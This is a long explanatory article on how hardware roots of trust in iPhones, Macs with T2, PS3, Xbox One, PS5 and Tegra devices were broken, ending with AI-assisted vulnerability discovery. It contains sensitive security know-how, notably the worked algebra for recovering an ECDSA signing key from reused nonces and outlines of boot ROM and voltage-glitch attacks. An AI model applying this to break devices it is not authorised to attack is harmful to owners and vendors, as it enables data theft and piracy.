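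- From the A13, another circuit, the Boot Monitor, computes the hash of sepOS. Apple designed it to keep those keys safe even if the Enclave's own boot ROM has a flaw.

The A12 and A13 phones that usbliter8 affects therefore have a stronger second line of defense than most phones exposed to checkm8. Paradigm Shift did not break the Enclave but warned that control of the main boot ROM could open new ways to attack it.

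### Blackbird, a flaw in the Enclave's own boot ROM

The Enclave's boot ROM is as permanent as the main one, and some versions also have a flaw, which the hacking group Pangu found. The iPhone Wiki's *blackbird Exploit* lists the A8, A9 and A10 as affected, along with the T2, a security chip Apple used in Macs.

The Enclave keeps its working data in a reserved part of the device's main memory, and the memory controller is supposed to keep the main processor out of it. The Enclave and the controller read the location of this part from the same registers, but the Enclave's boot ROM discards the highest bits of the value and the controller doesn't. If an attacker sets those bits, the controller guards one area while the Enclave uses another, which the attacker can read and change.

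The attacker must already control the main processor while the Enclave is still running its boot ROM. That is hard for an ordinary jailbreak, which starts much later, but checkm8 makes it possible. The Enclave was meant to protect data even after the main boot ROM was compromised, but on these chips two separate mistakes were enough to defeat both.

Memory encryption limited the damage on some chips. On the A8 and A9, an attacker can force the Enclave to use the same encryption key each time it starts, then record encrypted blocks of memory once and put them back after later restarts. The A10 and T2 generate a new random key at each start, so old recordings are useless and each attack has to begin with genuine Enclave software. Apple added protection against replaying old blocks in the A11, which is not on Blackbird's list.

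### What forensic firms could extract

Investigators distinguish between two states of a locked phone. Before first unlock, nobody has entered the passcode since the phone started, so most of the owner's data is still encrypted and the keys are unavailable. After first unlock, the phone keeps many of those keys available even when the screen is locked, so that apps can work in the background.

checkm8 can't take advantage of the second state directly. Putting a phone into DFU mode restarts it, which discards the keys. An examiner who uses the exploit always begins with a phone that is before first unlock, and what can be extracted after that depends on whether the examiner has the passcode.

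Without the passcode, attackers can extract only limited data from phones with a working Enclave. iDrop News' *Hackers Can Now Extract Some Passwords from Locked iPhones* reported that in 2019, soon after checkm8 came out, Elcomsoft extracted some email usernames and passwords from phones that hadn't been unlocked since they were turned on. A phone needs some of its data before anyone unlocks it, so it can't protect that data with the passcode. This partial access was still a loss for owners, because an attacker can use an email password to reset the passwords of other accounts.

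With the passcode, an examiner can extract all the files and the keychain, the database where an iPhone stores passwords. Elcomsoft's *iOS Forensic Toolkit 8.0 Now Official* listed 76 supported devices and systems from iOS 7.0 to 15.7. The tool changes only working memory, not storage, so another examiner can repeat the extraction and check the result. B2B Cyber Security's *iOS Extraction Toolkit 8 to extract iPhone and iPad* adds that the tool bypasses iOS's restrictions on a locked phone's USB port. On some later system versions, examiners had to remove the passcode first, but Elcomsoft's *Passcode removal requirement dropped for most checkm8 extractions* announced a way around this for most devices.

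The same tool could recover the passcode itself on 32-bit phones (up to the iPhone 5c), which have no Secure Enclave. The attacker controls the main boot ROM on both these phones and later ones, so comparing them gives the best evidence that the Enclave worked.

That protection didn't last on every chip. Elcomsoft's *iOS Forensic Toolkit 9.0* introduced passcode recovery for A8 and A8X devices, including the iPhone 6 and iPad Air 2. The company had not previously offered it for any device with a Secure Enclave. Elcomsoft may have used the Blackbird flaw, which is present in the A8.

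| Device | Passcode unknown | Passcode known |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit phones up to the iPhone 5c, without a Secure Enclave | The tool recovers the passcode | All files and the keychain |
| iPhone 6 and other A8 devices | The tool recovers the passcode, since version 9.0 | All files and the keychain |
| Most other 64-bit devices exposed to checkm8 | A limited part of the data | All files and the keychain |

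Even where such a tool exists, it has to guess the passcode. At one guess per second, trying all six-digit passcodes would take less than 12 days, while trying every combination of ten lowercase letters and digits would take more than 100 million years. The real speed depends on the device and the version of iOS. For this reason, Trail of Bits recommended a strong alphanumeric passcode in 2019, whatever phone the reader owned. The passcode is one of the few protections that owners can still improve on a device whose boot ROM is broken.

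### Macs with the T2 chip

Many Intel-based Macs sold between 2018 and 2020 contain a T2 chip, which checks the computer's startup software and encrypts its disk. The T2 is closely related to the A10 in the iPhone 7, and it inherited both the bug behind checkm8 and the Blackbird flaw.

The Enclave in the T2 normally stops with a fatal error if asked to decrypt data while the chip is in DFU mode. AppleInsider's *Apple's Mac T2 chip has an unfixable vulnerability* says that Blackbird bypasses this check and that an attacker with both exploits gains full control of the T2's operating system. According to the security company Intego, someone with physical access could alter the installed copy of macOS, load code into its kernel and repeatedly guess the password for FileVault, Apple's disk encryption. The security firm ironPeak said thieves could also bypass Activation Lock, which is meant to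 make a stolen Mac unusable, and resell the machine.

None of this reveals a strong FileVault password. But the T2 existed largely to protect Macs from people with physical access, and Intego concluded that these Macs were no longer safe to leave unattended, even when switched off.

### Affected devices that were still current in 2026

Some devices with broken boot ROMs were still running Apple's latest systems in 2026. Version 26 was the current generation until that fall.

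| Device | Chip | Exploit | Evidence of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 11 | A13 | usbliter8 | Ran iOS 26, and Apple planned to support it in iOS 27, according to TechSpot |
| Apple TV HD | A8 | checkm8 | Ran tvOS 26, according to Elcomsoft |
| Apple TV 4K, first generation | A10X | checkm8 | Ran tvOS 26, according to Elcomsoft |
| HomePod, first generation | A8 | checkm8 | Ran audioOS 26, according to Elcomsoft |

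The iPhone 11 was the oldest iPhone that could run iOS 26. The iPhone XS and XR, which usbliter8 also affects, could not run it, and neither could any iPhone vulnerable to checkm8.

The Apple TVs and the HomePod have no lock-screen passcode, so an examiner doesn't need one to get at their data. Afonin (2025), in *Exploring iPadOS, tvOS and audioOS 17 and 18 Devices*, notes that old devices of this kind still sync large amounts of personal data through iCloud, Apple's online storage service, so they are useful as secondary evidence. In September and October 2026 Elcomsoft added the second-generation Apple TV 4K, the Apple Watch Series 4 and 5 and the HomePod mini to the devices it can extract data from at the bootloader level. All have chips from the generations that usbliter8 affects.

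## How did the PlayStation 3's signatures reveal the signing key?

The Switch and iPhone exploits avoid the signature check. On Sony's PlayStation 3 (PS3), hackers learned to pass it by working out Sony's signing keys from signatures that Sony had distributed. The mistake was in Sony's signing software, not in the console's check. The software kept reusing a secret number that should have been new for every signature.

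fail0verflow, the group that later published one of the Switch exploits, announced this on December 29, 2010, at the 27th Chaos Communication Congress (27C3), a hacker conference in Berlin. Its talk was *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010). In the conference program, bushing and colleagues put PS3 sales at more than 35 million.

### How an ECDSA signature works

Sony signed its programs with ECDSA, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm. The elliptic curve is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + ax + b, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. A rule for adding two points always gives another point on the curve. Given an agreed point G and a whole number k, anyone can quickly compute kG, the sum of k copies of G. Nobody knows a feasible way to recover k from kG when the numbers are large.

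The signing key is a secret number d. The matching public key is the point Q = dG, which the console stores. To sign a program, the vendor hashes it, picks a nonce k, and computes the point kG. The x-coordinate of that point, reduced modulo n, is the first half of the signature, r. The second half is

s = k⁻¹(z + rd) mod n.

| Symbol | Meaning | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| n | The number of times G can be added to itself before the results repeat | Everyone |
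| d | The signing key | The vendor |
| k | The nonce, a secret number that must be new for each signature | The vendor |
| k⁻¹ | The number that gives 1 modulo n when multiplied by k | The vendor |
| z | The hash of the program, treated as a number | Anyone who can read the program |
| r, s | The signature | Anyone who can read the signature |

The console checks a signature by computing (z/s)G + (r/s)Q. Since Q is dG, this equals ((z + rd)/s)G, which is kG if the signature is genuine. The console then compares the x-coordinate of this point with r. The check does not reveal k or d.

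A single signature gives an outsider one equation with two unknowns, k and d. (The value r also depends on k, but nobody can compute k from r alone.) A second signature adds another equation, but it also adds another unknown if the vendor used a new nonce.

### Two signatures with the same nonce

If the vendor uses the same k twice, r is also the same both times, and the two equations contain only two unknowns:

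s₁ = k⁻¹(z₁ + rd) and s₂ = k⁻¹(z₂ + rd), both modulo n.

Subtracting one from the other removes the term rd and leaves s₁ − s₂ = k⁻¹(z₁ − z₂). This gives the nonce, and then the signing key:

k = (z₁ − z₂)/(s₁ − s₂) mod n

d = (s₁k − z₁)/r mod n

(The fail0verflow slides contain the same algebra with different letters: m for the nonce, k for the signing key and e for the hash.)

As an example with small numbers, suppose n = 23, the signing key d = 7 and the nonce k = 5. For simplicity, we set r = 11 instead of computing it from a curve. Two programs have the hashes z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 10. Dividing by a number modulo 23 means multiplying by its inverse, and the inverse of 5 is 14, because 5 × 14 = 70, which is one more than 3 × 23.

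| Step | Calculation | Result modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor computes rd | 11 × 7 = 77 | 8 |
| The vendor signs program 1 | 14 × (3 + 8) = 154 | s₁ = 16 |
| The vendor signs program 2 | 14 × (10 + 8) = 252 | s₂ = 22 |
| An outsider subtracts the hashes | 3 − 10 = −7 | 16 |
| The outsider subtracts the signatures | 16 − 22 = −6 | 17 |
| The outsider divides (the inverse of 17 is 19) | 16 × 19 = 304 | k = 5 |
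| The outsider computes the signing key | (16 × 5 − 3)/11 = 77/11 | d = 7 |

Sony's n has 49 digits, which makes guessing d hopeless but barely slows this calculation. In a comment on the Slashdot post *Playstation 3 Code Signing Cracked For Good* (samzenpus, 2010), fail0verflow member marcan wrote that the calculation takes milliseconds.

Accounts differ on how widely Sony reused its nonces. *My favorite huge number*, the script of a video about the case, describes the same nonce in every signature. A comment quoted in a newsgroup thread, *Alleged recovery of PS3 ECDSA private key from signatures* (Grieu, 2010), describes a different nonce for each key, repeated across versions of the same loader, as if Sony's programmers had mistaken the nonce for part of the key. If each key has its own nonce, an outsider needs two signatures to compute each key, but if all the keys share one, anyone who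 has found it can compute each remaining key from a single signature made with that key.

### OtherOS and the hackers' motive

The PS3 went on sale in November 2006 with a feature, OtherOS, that let owners install Linux. A hypervisor, a program that controls what an operating system can access, blocked Linux from using the console's 3D graphics. In September 2009 Sony introduced a slimmer PS3 without OtherOS. *Playstation 3 Hacking* reports that this prompted George Hotz, already known for unlocking the iPhone, to attack the hypervisor.

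In January 2010 Hotz used fault injection to break into the PlayStation 3's hypervisor. He disturbed the memory connection just as the hypervisor was withdrawing the kernel's access to a block of memory. The hypervisor then treated the block as free, but the kernel could still write to it. If the hypervisor later placed one of its own memory maps there, he could edit the map to gain access to everything. The attack was unreliable and needed awkward hardware, and fail0verflow considered it mostly academic.

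Sony responded by removing OtherOS from the older consoles as well. PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) gave "security concerns" as the reason. Owners who refused the update lost access to the PlayStation Network and to any games or Blu-ray films that needed the new software.

pytey, another member of fail0verflow, said in the BBC's *iPhone hacker publishes secret Sony PlayStation 3 key* that the removal had made the console "a valid target" and was the group's motive. During the talk, the programmer Michael Steil argued that this was part of a pattern. Hackers had broken into most closed devices within about a year, usually to run their own software, and piracy had followed as a side effect. The PS3 had lasted four years, but by Steil's count only 12 months from the point when Sony closed it, the same as Microsoft's Xbox 360.

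Steil added that correlation is not causation, and one Slashdot commenter rejected the theory. The commenter argued that people had always had reasons to attack the PS3, such as piracy and the blocked 3D graphics, but its outer defenses had been good. Sony had some grounds for its decision, since many people thought Hotz had used OtherOS to get in. But the decision did not keep hackers out for long, and it gave capable people who had been content with Linux a reason to look for another way in. Their motive can explain only when they looked, because the repeated nonces were already in Sony's files for anyone who could decrypt them.

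Sony's removal of OtherOS also led to a long lawsuit with its customers. In January 2014, an appeals court held that the removal had not breached an express warranty, because Sony's terms had warned that updates might remove functions. The same ruling revived some of the owners' other claims, according to *Ninth Circuit revives consumer claims against Sony* (2014). Sony settled without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement in *In Re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2018).

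### How the team got readable signatures

Calculating the signing key requires two signatures and the hashes of the programs they belong to. Sony encrypted its programs, so fail0verflow had to decrypt them first. The transcript of the Chaos Communication Congress talk *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010) describes how the team did this.

Hackers gained access to the console through PSJailbreak, a USB stick that unknown makers had released earlier in 2010. It emulated a USB hub with several devices attached. One of these devices reported a different length when the console requested the same information a second time, which caused the kernel to overwrite a pointer and run code from the stick. The kernel did not prevent data from running as code, and the hypervisor did not check that code was signed. This was already enough for piracy, because a modified kernel could run copied games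 from the hard drive.

Sony fixed the USB bug with an update, but owners could go back to the older software through a service mode that reinstalled the system without checking the version. A USB device unlocked this mode by proving that it held a secret key, and the console had to contain the same key to check the device's response. Once hackers had broken into the console, they could read the key and build their own unlocking devices.

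fail0verflow used the USB exploit to replace the PS3's normal operating system with a program of its own, AsbestOS, which could start Linux or let the team control the console from a PC. The next obstacle was the part of the chip where Sony handled its secrets. The PS3's Cell processor has one main core and eight small ones. A small core can enter an isolated mode, in which the hardware loads an encrypted program, verifies it and shuts the rest of the chip out of that core's memory, apart from a small area for messages. Sony's loaders, the programs that decrypt and check each part of the system, ran in this mode.

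The team found two ways around the isolation:

- The loaders would decrypt Sony's files for whoever controlled the main core. The team could therefore read most of Sony's code without having any keys.
- One loader, lv2ldr, copied in a list of withdrawn software versions before checking it. The list itself stated how long it was, and lv2ldr did not check this number. An oversized list overwrote the loader's own code, so the team's code ran inside the isolated core and sent out the keys stored there.

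The stolen keys were symmetric AES keys, which let the team decrypt the headers of Sony's program files, where the signatures were. Anyone who compared two signatures could then see that r was the same in both. Encryption had probably kept Sony's mistake from being noticed for years, but it could only do so while the AES keys in every console stayed secret.

### What fail0verflow withheld and Hotz published

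fail0verflow had calculated several signing keys, including the one for the kernel. It did not yet have the keys for the hypervisor or for games. To calculate those, it first needed decrypted copies of the relevant loaders.

fail0verflow published its method but not the keys. On January 2, 2011, four days after the group's talk, Hotz posted a set of keys for metldr, the program that checks the other loaders. According to Engadget's *Hacker GeoHot claims release of PS3 root key* (2011), the keys could reportedly allow any unsigned code to run. Hotz thanked fail0verflow for help with the "asymmetric" part, meaning the signing key, and posted a small "Hello World" program as proof, according to The Escapist. He did not explain how he had extracted metldr's secrets. Sony sued him nine days after he posted the keys.

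Hackers and reporters often used "PS3 keys" to mean both keys extracted from the console and keys that had never been stored in it, so the two kinds are easy to confuse.

| Key | Where Sony kept it | How outsiders got it | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service-mode key | In every console | Read it out after breaking into the system | Return to older system software |
| AES keys of the loaders | In the loaders, on every console | Read them out of the isolated core | Decrypt Sony's programs and signatures |
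| Signing key for the kernel | At Sony | Calculated it from two signatures | Sign a modified kernel |
| AES keys in metldr | In metldr, on every console | Hotz read them out by a method he kept secret | Decrypt the other loaders |
| Signing key for the loaders | At Sony | Hotz calculated it, with fail0verflow's method | Sign replacement loaders |
| Root key of each console | In fuses, different in each console | fail0verflow did not have it | Decrypt that console's first loaders |

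Hotz told the BBC that he hated the thought of enabling piracy and regarded the publication as "more academic than anything else". fail0verflow disagreed with his decision, expecting it to help pirates and accomplish nothing useful. But the group's own caution could cause only a short delay, because once the method was public, the arithmetic was trivial and the only remaining protection was the difficulty of extracting the programs from the console.

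### Which keys could Sony replace?

Sony could update most PS3 software, but not the boot ROM or two loaders, bootldr and metldr. The loaders were in ordinary flash memory, which software can rewrite, but the factory had encrypted them with a key unique to each console. According to *Per Console Keys* on PSDevWiki, a wiki about the console's internals, the processor's fuses hold this root key. A single update for all consoles therefore could not include new loaders that every console could decrypt.

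PSDevWiki's *Boot Order* and fail0verflow's slides together show where in the boot sequence the replaceable keys began. A stage's key must be in place before that stage runs, so Sony could replace the key only by replacing whatever contained it.

| Stage | What it does | What contains the key that protects it | Could an update replace that key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bootldr | Sets up the main hardware and starts lv0 | Fuses in the processor | No |
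| lv0 | Finishes the hardware setup and starts metldr | bootldr | No |
| metldr | Decrypts and checks the other loaders | Fuses in the processor | No |
| lv1ldr, lv2ldr, isoldr and appldr | Decrypt the hypervisor, the kernel, security modules and games | metldr | No |
| lv1 | The hypervisor | lv1ldr | Yes |
| lv2 | The kernel | lv2ldr | Yes |
| Games | – | appldr | Yes |

If outsiders had obtained only the kernel's signing key, Sony could have released a new lv2ldr containing a different public key, and the console would then have rejected kernels signed with the old key. So fail0verflow's work alone left Sony some room to recover, at least in theory.

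Publishing the key for the loaders removed most of that room. Anyone could now sign their own lv2ldr, which could accept any kernel they liked, and metldr would approve it. Sony could not give metldr a different public key in the consoles it had sold. (The key for lv0, one level further up, leaked in 2012.)

Even the replaceable keys offered less protection than the table suggests, because owners could restore old software. Sony kept a list of withdrawn versions to prevent this, but according to the slides, the early stages, including lv2ldr, could not be withdrawn. To protect these stages, the console read them from flash memory and ran them, then read them again to verify them. Someone with the right hardware could supply an old version for the first reading and the current one for the second. fail0verflow concluded that once a loader was broken, it would stay broken.

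### A forged signature looks like a real one

Someone with the signing key does not need to interfere with the console, because their signatures pass its usual check. In its talk, fail0verflow said its signatures were "every bit as valid as Sony's official signatures".

A lost signing key can do more damage than the tethered exploits for the Switch and the iPhone. A PS3 owner could install modified system software like an official update, and it stayed in place after a restart. GamesIndustry.biz's *tech focus the new ps3 hack* describes a time when a memory stick with such an update was enough to compromise any PS3 on the market. The method needed no cable or soldering, so people with no technical skill could use the work of a few experts.

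An exposed key can also compromise other products that trust it. Hotz said the number he published also worked on the PlayStation Portable, Sony's handheld console.

A forged signature made with the real key is valid, so the console cannot detect the forgery by checking the signature. Sony could only stop trusting the key or find another way to recognize its own software, and banning an old key outright would also have blocked genuine programs signed with it. pytey told the BBC that only new hardware could fix the problem. Sony still tried to limit the damage with updates, beginning with firmware 3.56.

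### Better nonces, and why they came too late

Sony could have avoided the problem by choosing a new random k for each signature. fail0verflow showed Sony's signing code next to its own, which generated k by reading fresh random bytes from the operating system each time. Sony could also have caught the mistake by signing two different files and comparing the signatures, which would have had the same r.

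ECDSA's dependence on random numbers is a risk even when no nonce repeats. Trail of Bits' *ECDSA* describes attacks that need only partial information about the nonces. A fault in YubiKeys, small devices used for logging in, left up to 80 bits of each nonce fixed, and five signatures were enough to recover a key. With a 256-bit curve, as few as four fixed bits can be enough if the attacker collects more signatures.

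The cryptographers in Grieu's thread disagreed about how far the algorithm was to blame. Peter Gutmann called ECDSA and its older relative DSA "extremely brittle", while Tom St Denis blamed the way Sony had used them. Grieu pointed out that an error during one common way of computing an RSA signature can also reveal the private key. Sony ignored a basic rule of ECDSA, but ECDSA was also a risky choice for a key that nobody can replace, because one small mistake in signing can reveal it.

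Deterministic nonces remove the need for random numbers during signing. RFC 6979, a specification that Thomas Pornin published in 2013, computes k by putting the signing key and the program's hash through a keyed hash function. Different programs get unrelated nonces, and nobody can predict them without the signing key. Signing the same program twice produces the same k and the same signature, so an attacker who tries to calculate k from the differences between the two gets only 0/0. Trail of Bits recommends EdDSA, a newer signature scheme that also avoids random nonces.

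A vendor can correct how it chooses k without changing the devices that check its ECDSA signatures, because the check never uses k directly. Sony could have corrected its signing software on the day of the talk, and every PS3 would have accepted the new signatures.

That would have protected only keys that Sony had not yet misused. The old signatures were on game discs, in downloaded updates and in the memory of millions of consoles, and anyone could later calculate a key from two signatures that it had made with the same nonce. marcan confirmed on Slashdot that the team could not calculate a new key if Sony used it safely. But he expected a new key to help Sony little, because owners could go back to software that trusted the old one. Sony could not replace the loaders' key on existing consoles, because the old public key was in metldr.

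## How long do hardware roots of trust last?

The PS3 had been on sale for about four years when fail0verflow gave its talk. Other devices have lasted from about one year to more than twelve. The times below run from the month a device went on sale to the month someone made a break public.

| Device | On sale | Public break | Kind of break | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 (Fusée Gelée, ShofEL2) | Boot ROM bug | 1.1 |
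| iPhone X | November 2017 | September 2019 (checkm8) | Boot ROM bug | 1.9 |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | December 2010 | Signing keys recovered by outsiders | 4.1 |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | December 2025 | ROM keys, allegedly leaked | 5.1 |
| iPhone XS | September 2018 | June 2026 (usbliter8) | USB controller bug, exposed by the boot ROM | 7.7 |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 (Bliss) | Fault injection | 12.3 |

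### Why these numbers can mislead

Some attackers had their exploits long before the public did. axi0mX had the bug behind checkm8 when the iPhone X was less than a year old, and hackers may have broken into the Switch about six months after it went on sale. The trade-secrets lawsuit over usbliter8 suggests that a company may have had that exploit before Paradigm Shift published it. For someone who needs protection from a police laboratory or a spy agency, each figure is therefore best treated as an upper limit.

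The measured lifetime also depends on the starting date. The bug behind checkm8 was already in the iPhone 4S, which Apple released in October 2011, so it went unpublished for almost eight years. Counting from the iPhone X's launch gives only two years, mainly because Apple shipped that phone with a bug that was already years old.

The table is also biased the other way, because it lists only devices with a known break. No published boot ROM exploit works on Apple's A14, which went on sale in October 2020. Leaving out such chips makes roots of trust look weaker than they are.

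Finally, a device can last because few capable people are attacking it. Markus Gaasedelen, the security researcher who broke the Xbox One about twelve years after its release, started in early 2024, so his attack took about two years of work. If Michael Steil was right that hackers mostly want to run their own software, Xbox One owners had less reason to attack the console, because Microsoft had let them run their own apps in a developer mode since 2016. The PlayStation 4 went on sale in the same month as the Xbox One, and hackers had jailbroken it by 2016, according to Kotaku.

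### Bliss: two faults in one startup

Microsoft expected hackers to break some of the Xbox One's software and planned how to recover. *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the RE//verse conference's summary of Gaasedelen's talk, describes separate protections for the console's apps, kernel, hypervisor and firmware. Their encryption keys changed over time, so someone who broke one version could not use it to decrypt the next. The only critical code outside this system was the boot ROM of the Platform Security Processor, a small processor that starts before the main ones and checks their software.

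That boot ROM was far better defended than the one in the first Switch. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One*, it contains only about 19 kilobytes of executable code. Error-correcting codes protect each instruction the processor fetches, and a memory protection unit confines each part of the program to its own area of memory. The boot ROM also pauses for random lengths of time, so an attacker can't hit a particular instruction by waiting a fixed time after power-on. There are 37 of these pauses, which take up about half of the roughly 300,000 instructions in a startup, according to The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a retelling of the talk.

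Bliss, the attack Gaasedelen presented in March 2026, uses fault injection. It briefly pulls down the chip's supply voltage twice during one startup.

The boot ROM sets up the memory protection unit in a loop, one area at a time, and then switches it on. A voltage drop during the loop makes the processor exit it early and skip the instruction that switches the unit on.

A little later, the boot ROM copies the header of the next bootloader from flash memory, where the attacker has placed their own data. While copying, the processor holds pieces of this data in its registers, the small stores it uses for calculations. After copying, it should restore the registers' earlier contents, including the address from which to continue. A voltage drop at that moment prevents this, and the processor jumps to an address taken from the attacker's data.

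Had the memory protection unit been on, an attacker who diverted the copy could have reached only the small area that the copying code needs. With the unit off, the attacker can run a program hidden in the header and take over the whole security processor before the boot ROM has derived any keys or checked any signature. The attacker can then decrypt and replace all later stages, up to the hypervisor and the operating system.

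Each voltage drop worked about 1% of the time, so both worked in about one startup in 10,000. That rate is enough for equipment that restarts the console automatically. After 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, and after 30,000 it is about 95%. The CyberSec Guru reports that the finished attack took 1 to 30 minutes. The two accounts are consistent only if the equipment made about ten attempts a second, or if Gaasedelen's later tuning improved the odds.

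Finding the right settings took millions of restarts, which wore out several of the console's storage chips. Repeating the attack takes much less equipment: a cheap microcontroller, a transistor and three or four wires soldered to the circuit board. The user also has to remove some of the capacitors that keep the chip's voltage steady. This is well beyond most owners, although they could break into a Switch with a bent piece of wire and a USB cable.

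Bliss works only on early units of the original Xbox One. Kotaku reports that the later Xbox One S and One X are not affected. The CyberSec Guru says only the 2013 models are vulnerable, because by the end of 2014 Microsoft had switched on circuits that detect sudden voltage drops. An original Xbox One built in 2015 may therefore be safe. Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could glitch the code that reads those circuits, but he had no plans to try.

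TechSpot called Bliss the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defenses. In *Achieving Bliss Part 1*, Torus, an outsider, describes re-creating a preliminary glitch that Gaasedelen had used to study the boot ROM. The glitch makes the chip ignore a fuse setting and output diagnostic codes that show how far startup has progressed. This confirms that a voltage drop can push this boot ROM past a check, but Torus had not yet reproduced either of the faults that the attack itself uses.

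### What can the leaked PS5 keys do?

Alleged PS5 ROM keys appeared online on December 31, 2025. If they are real, they can probably decrypt future versions of the bootloader as well as the current one, because consoles already sold have to decrypt each new version with keys that Sony can't change. Hackers could then compare two versions to see what Sony had fixed, as axi0mX did with iBoot. The Xbox One's changing keys were meant to prevent this.

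Being able to decrypt a bootloader does not let anyone sign one. Tom's Hardware blurred this difference when it wrote that the PS5 uses the ROM keys to check that the bootloader is valid. If the PS5 did rely on one of these keys for that check instead of a signature, the leak would be much worse.

The jailbreaks that followed in 2026 appear to have been ordinary. *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation* (Hawking, 2026) describes an exploit from late September that works on system software up to version 13.60, which Sony released in July. On October 20, *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (Campbell, 2026) reported a video of an apparent kernel exploit on the newest version.

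Sony can fix a kernel bug in an update. The limit at version 13.60 also points to a software flaw, because someone who controlled the boot ROM or could sign a bootloader could choose which system software ran, regardless of the installed version.

Sony can fix a kernel bug even if hackers have the ROM keys, so Tom's Hardware went too far when it wrote that Sony could not release an update to stop future kernel exploits on these consoles. The keys may have helped hackers study the console, but Hawking's account does not mention them. Hawking speculates instead that AI coding assistants may have sped up the work, but acknowledges that only the hackers know.

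The 5.1 years in the table are therefore how long the PS5's boot code stayed secret, not how long its signature checks worked. Secrecy still has some value, since on the PS3 it had kept hackers from seeing the repeated nonces.

### A second unpatchable Tegra

When Temkin published the Switch bug in 2018, she believed it affected only Tegra chips older than the X2. The X2 turned out to have a different flaw in the same place, the USB recovery mode in its boot ROM. Katze showed an exploit for it in *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025. The flaw affects every Tegra X2, and no update can fix it.

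Katze had started with an augmented-reality headset that Magic Leap made with this chip. In mid-2024 a friend pointed out that the company was turning off the servers needed to activate these headsets, which were nearly useless without activation. As with Sony's removal of OtherOS, a company had taken away something its customers had paid for, and a skilled person responded by attacking the hardware.

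Katze first found two bugs in the headset's bootloader, which was based on code Nvidia had made available. One gave control of the headset over USB, and the other made that control last through restarts. A vendor can fix bootloader bugs. Katze then used fault injection to read the boot ROM out of a developer's version of the chip, and found the permanent flaw in the extracted code. Hackers had found the Tegra X1's USB bug the same way.

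This flaw was harder to exploit than the one in the Switch because it gave access only to memory that the USB controller could reach. Katze still ran code at the chip's highest privilege level.

The chip went on sale in 2017, so its root of trust lasted more than eight years before a public software exploit. Bittner and colleagues had read out its boot ROM by 2021, but for another four years nobody published a bug that could be exploited without glitching.

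The exploit also works on the computers in Tesla's Autopilot 2 and 2.5 driver-assistance hardware. Cars stay on the road much longer than most people keep a phone. A root of trust that lasts eight years may be enough for a headset, but an eight-year-old car may have years of use left.

### Does AI find these flaws faster?

Gaasedelen used AI to write programs that emulated the Xbox One's boot ROM and the parts connected to it, so he could test attacks without more hardware. AI was useful support here, but it's hard to say how much time it saved. Two other cases from 2026 give better evidence.

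*jailbreaking the switch 2* (Hajhamid, 2026), published in October, describes what may be the first jailbreak of Nintendo's Switch 2. Hajhamid had help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and connected it to the console with devices that sent controller inputs and captured the screen. A small motorized lever pressed the power button whenever the console crashed.

Codex first tried to break in through the web browser, using a known bug. It gained some control over what the browser ran, but pointer authentication and other strong defenses kept it from running arbitrary code. Hajhamid then suggested SmileBASIC, a programming app for the first Switch that also runs on the new console and was likely to have weaker defenses.

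Codex found a bug in how the app removed items from a list. The app added two numbers to check that a request stayed within the list, but large enough numbers made the sum wrap around to a negative value, which passed the check. Codex developed this into a way to run code inside the app. To get further into the system, Hajhamid targeted the console's file management service, which copied long file paths into a buffer too small for them.

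Hajhamid says the jailbreak took about two weeks of substantial effort. That is fast for one person working on a new console, but we don't know how long it would have taken the same person without AI. By then the Switch 2 had been on sale for 16 months, longer than the first Switch lasted, and its root of trust was still intact. Codex clearly did some of the skilled work of finding and exploiting a bug, but Hajhamid chose the target that got the project past the browser.

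The broken root of trust in the first Switch also helped, because it allowed Hajhamid to decrypt and read that console's software, including code for a file service that was probably similar to the new one. A permanent break in one product can therefore make a company's next product easier to attack if the two share software.

Nintendo could still respond, and it removed SmileBASIC from its online store within days. On November 10, less than three weeks after Hajhamid announced the jailbreak, system software version 23.5.0 fixed the vulnerability that let an attacker escape the app, according to *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026). The bug in SmileBASIC remained, but on updated consoles it let an attacker do little more than the app already allowed.

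The second case is stronger evidence that AI speeds up discovery. EDK II is open-source code that most hardware makers use in the firmware that starts their computers. In May 2026, Google's Gemini models found a serious bug in it, and in early September an unreleased Anthropic model found the same bug independently, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026).

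The bug dates from April 2008. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* that the project's maintainers had revised the code four times since then. Security auditors had reviewed it, and other projects had fuzzed it (fed it large numbers of malformed inputs). None of them noticed the bug. Anthropic's model found it by reading the code, without crash reports or testing tools to narrow the search.

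Two AI systems found the same bug within about four months, which is unlikely to be luck. But people also find the same bugs independently, as at least half a dozen people and teams did with the Tegra X1 bug. This part of EDK II had also lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, so the models may have been searching code that few experts were checking.

That can't explain all of AI's recent results. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model built against some of the most closely watched software. They include ways to run code through the Chrome and Safari browsers and to get past Android's lock screen.

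The code in boot ROMs is usually secret, which gives them one advantage over this software. Someone has to extract the code from the chip first, as Katze did with fault injection, and reading source code faster doesn't help with that. Once one person has extracted and shared the code, anyone can give it to a model, and search it again with a better model a year later. These searches may find flaws in boot code that human experts examined without success in 2021.

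### The same mistake in code that vendors can replace

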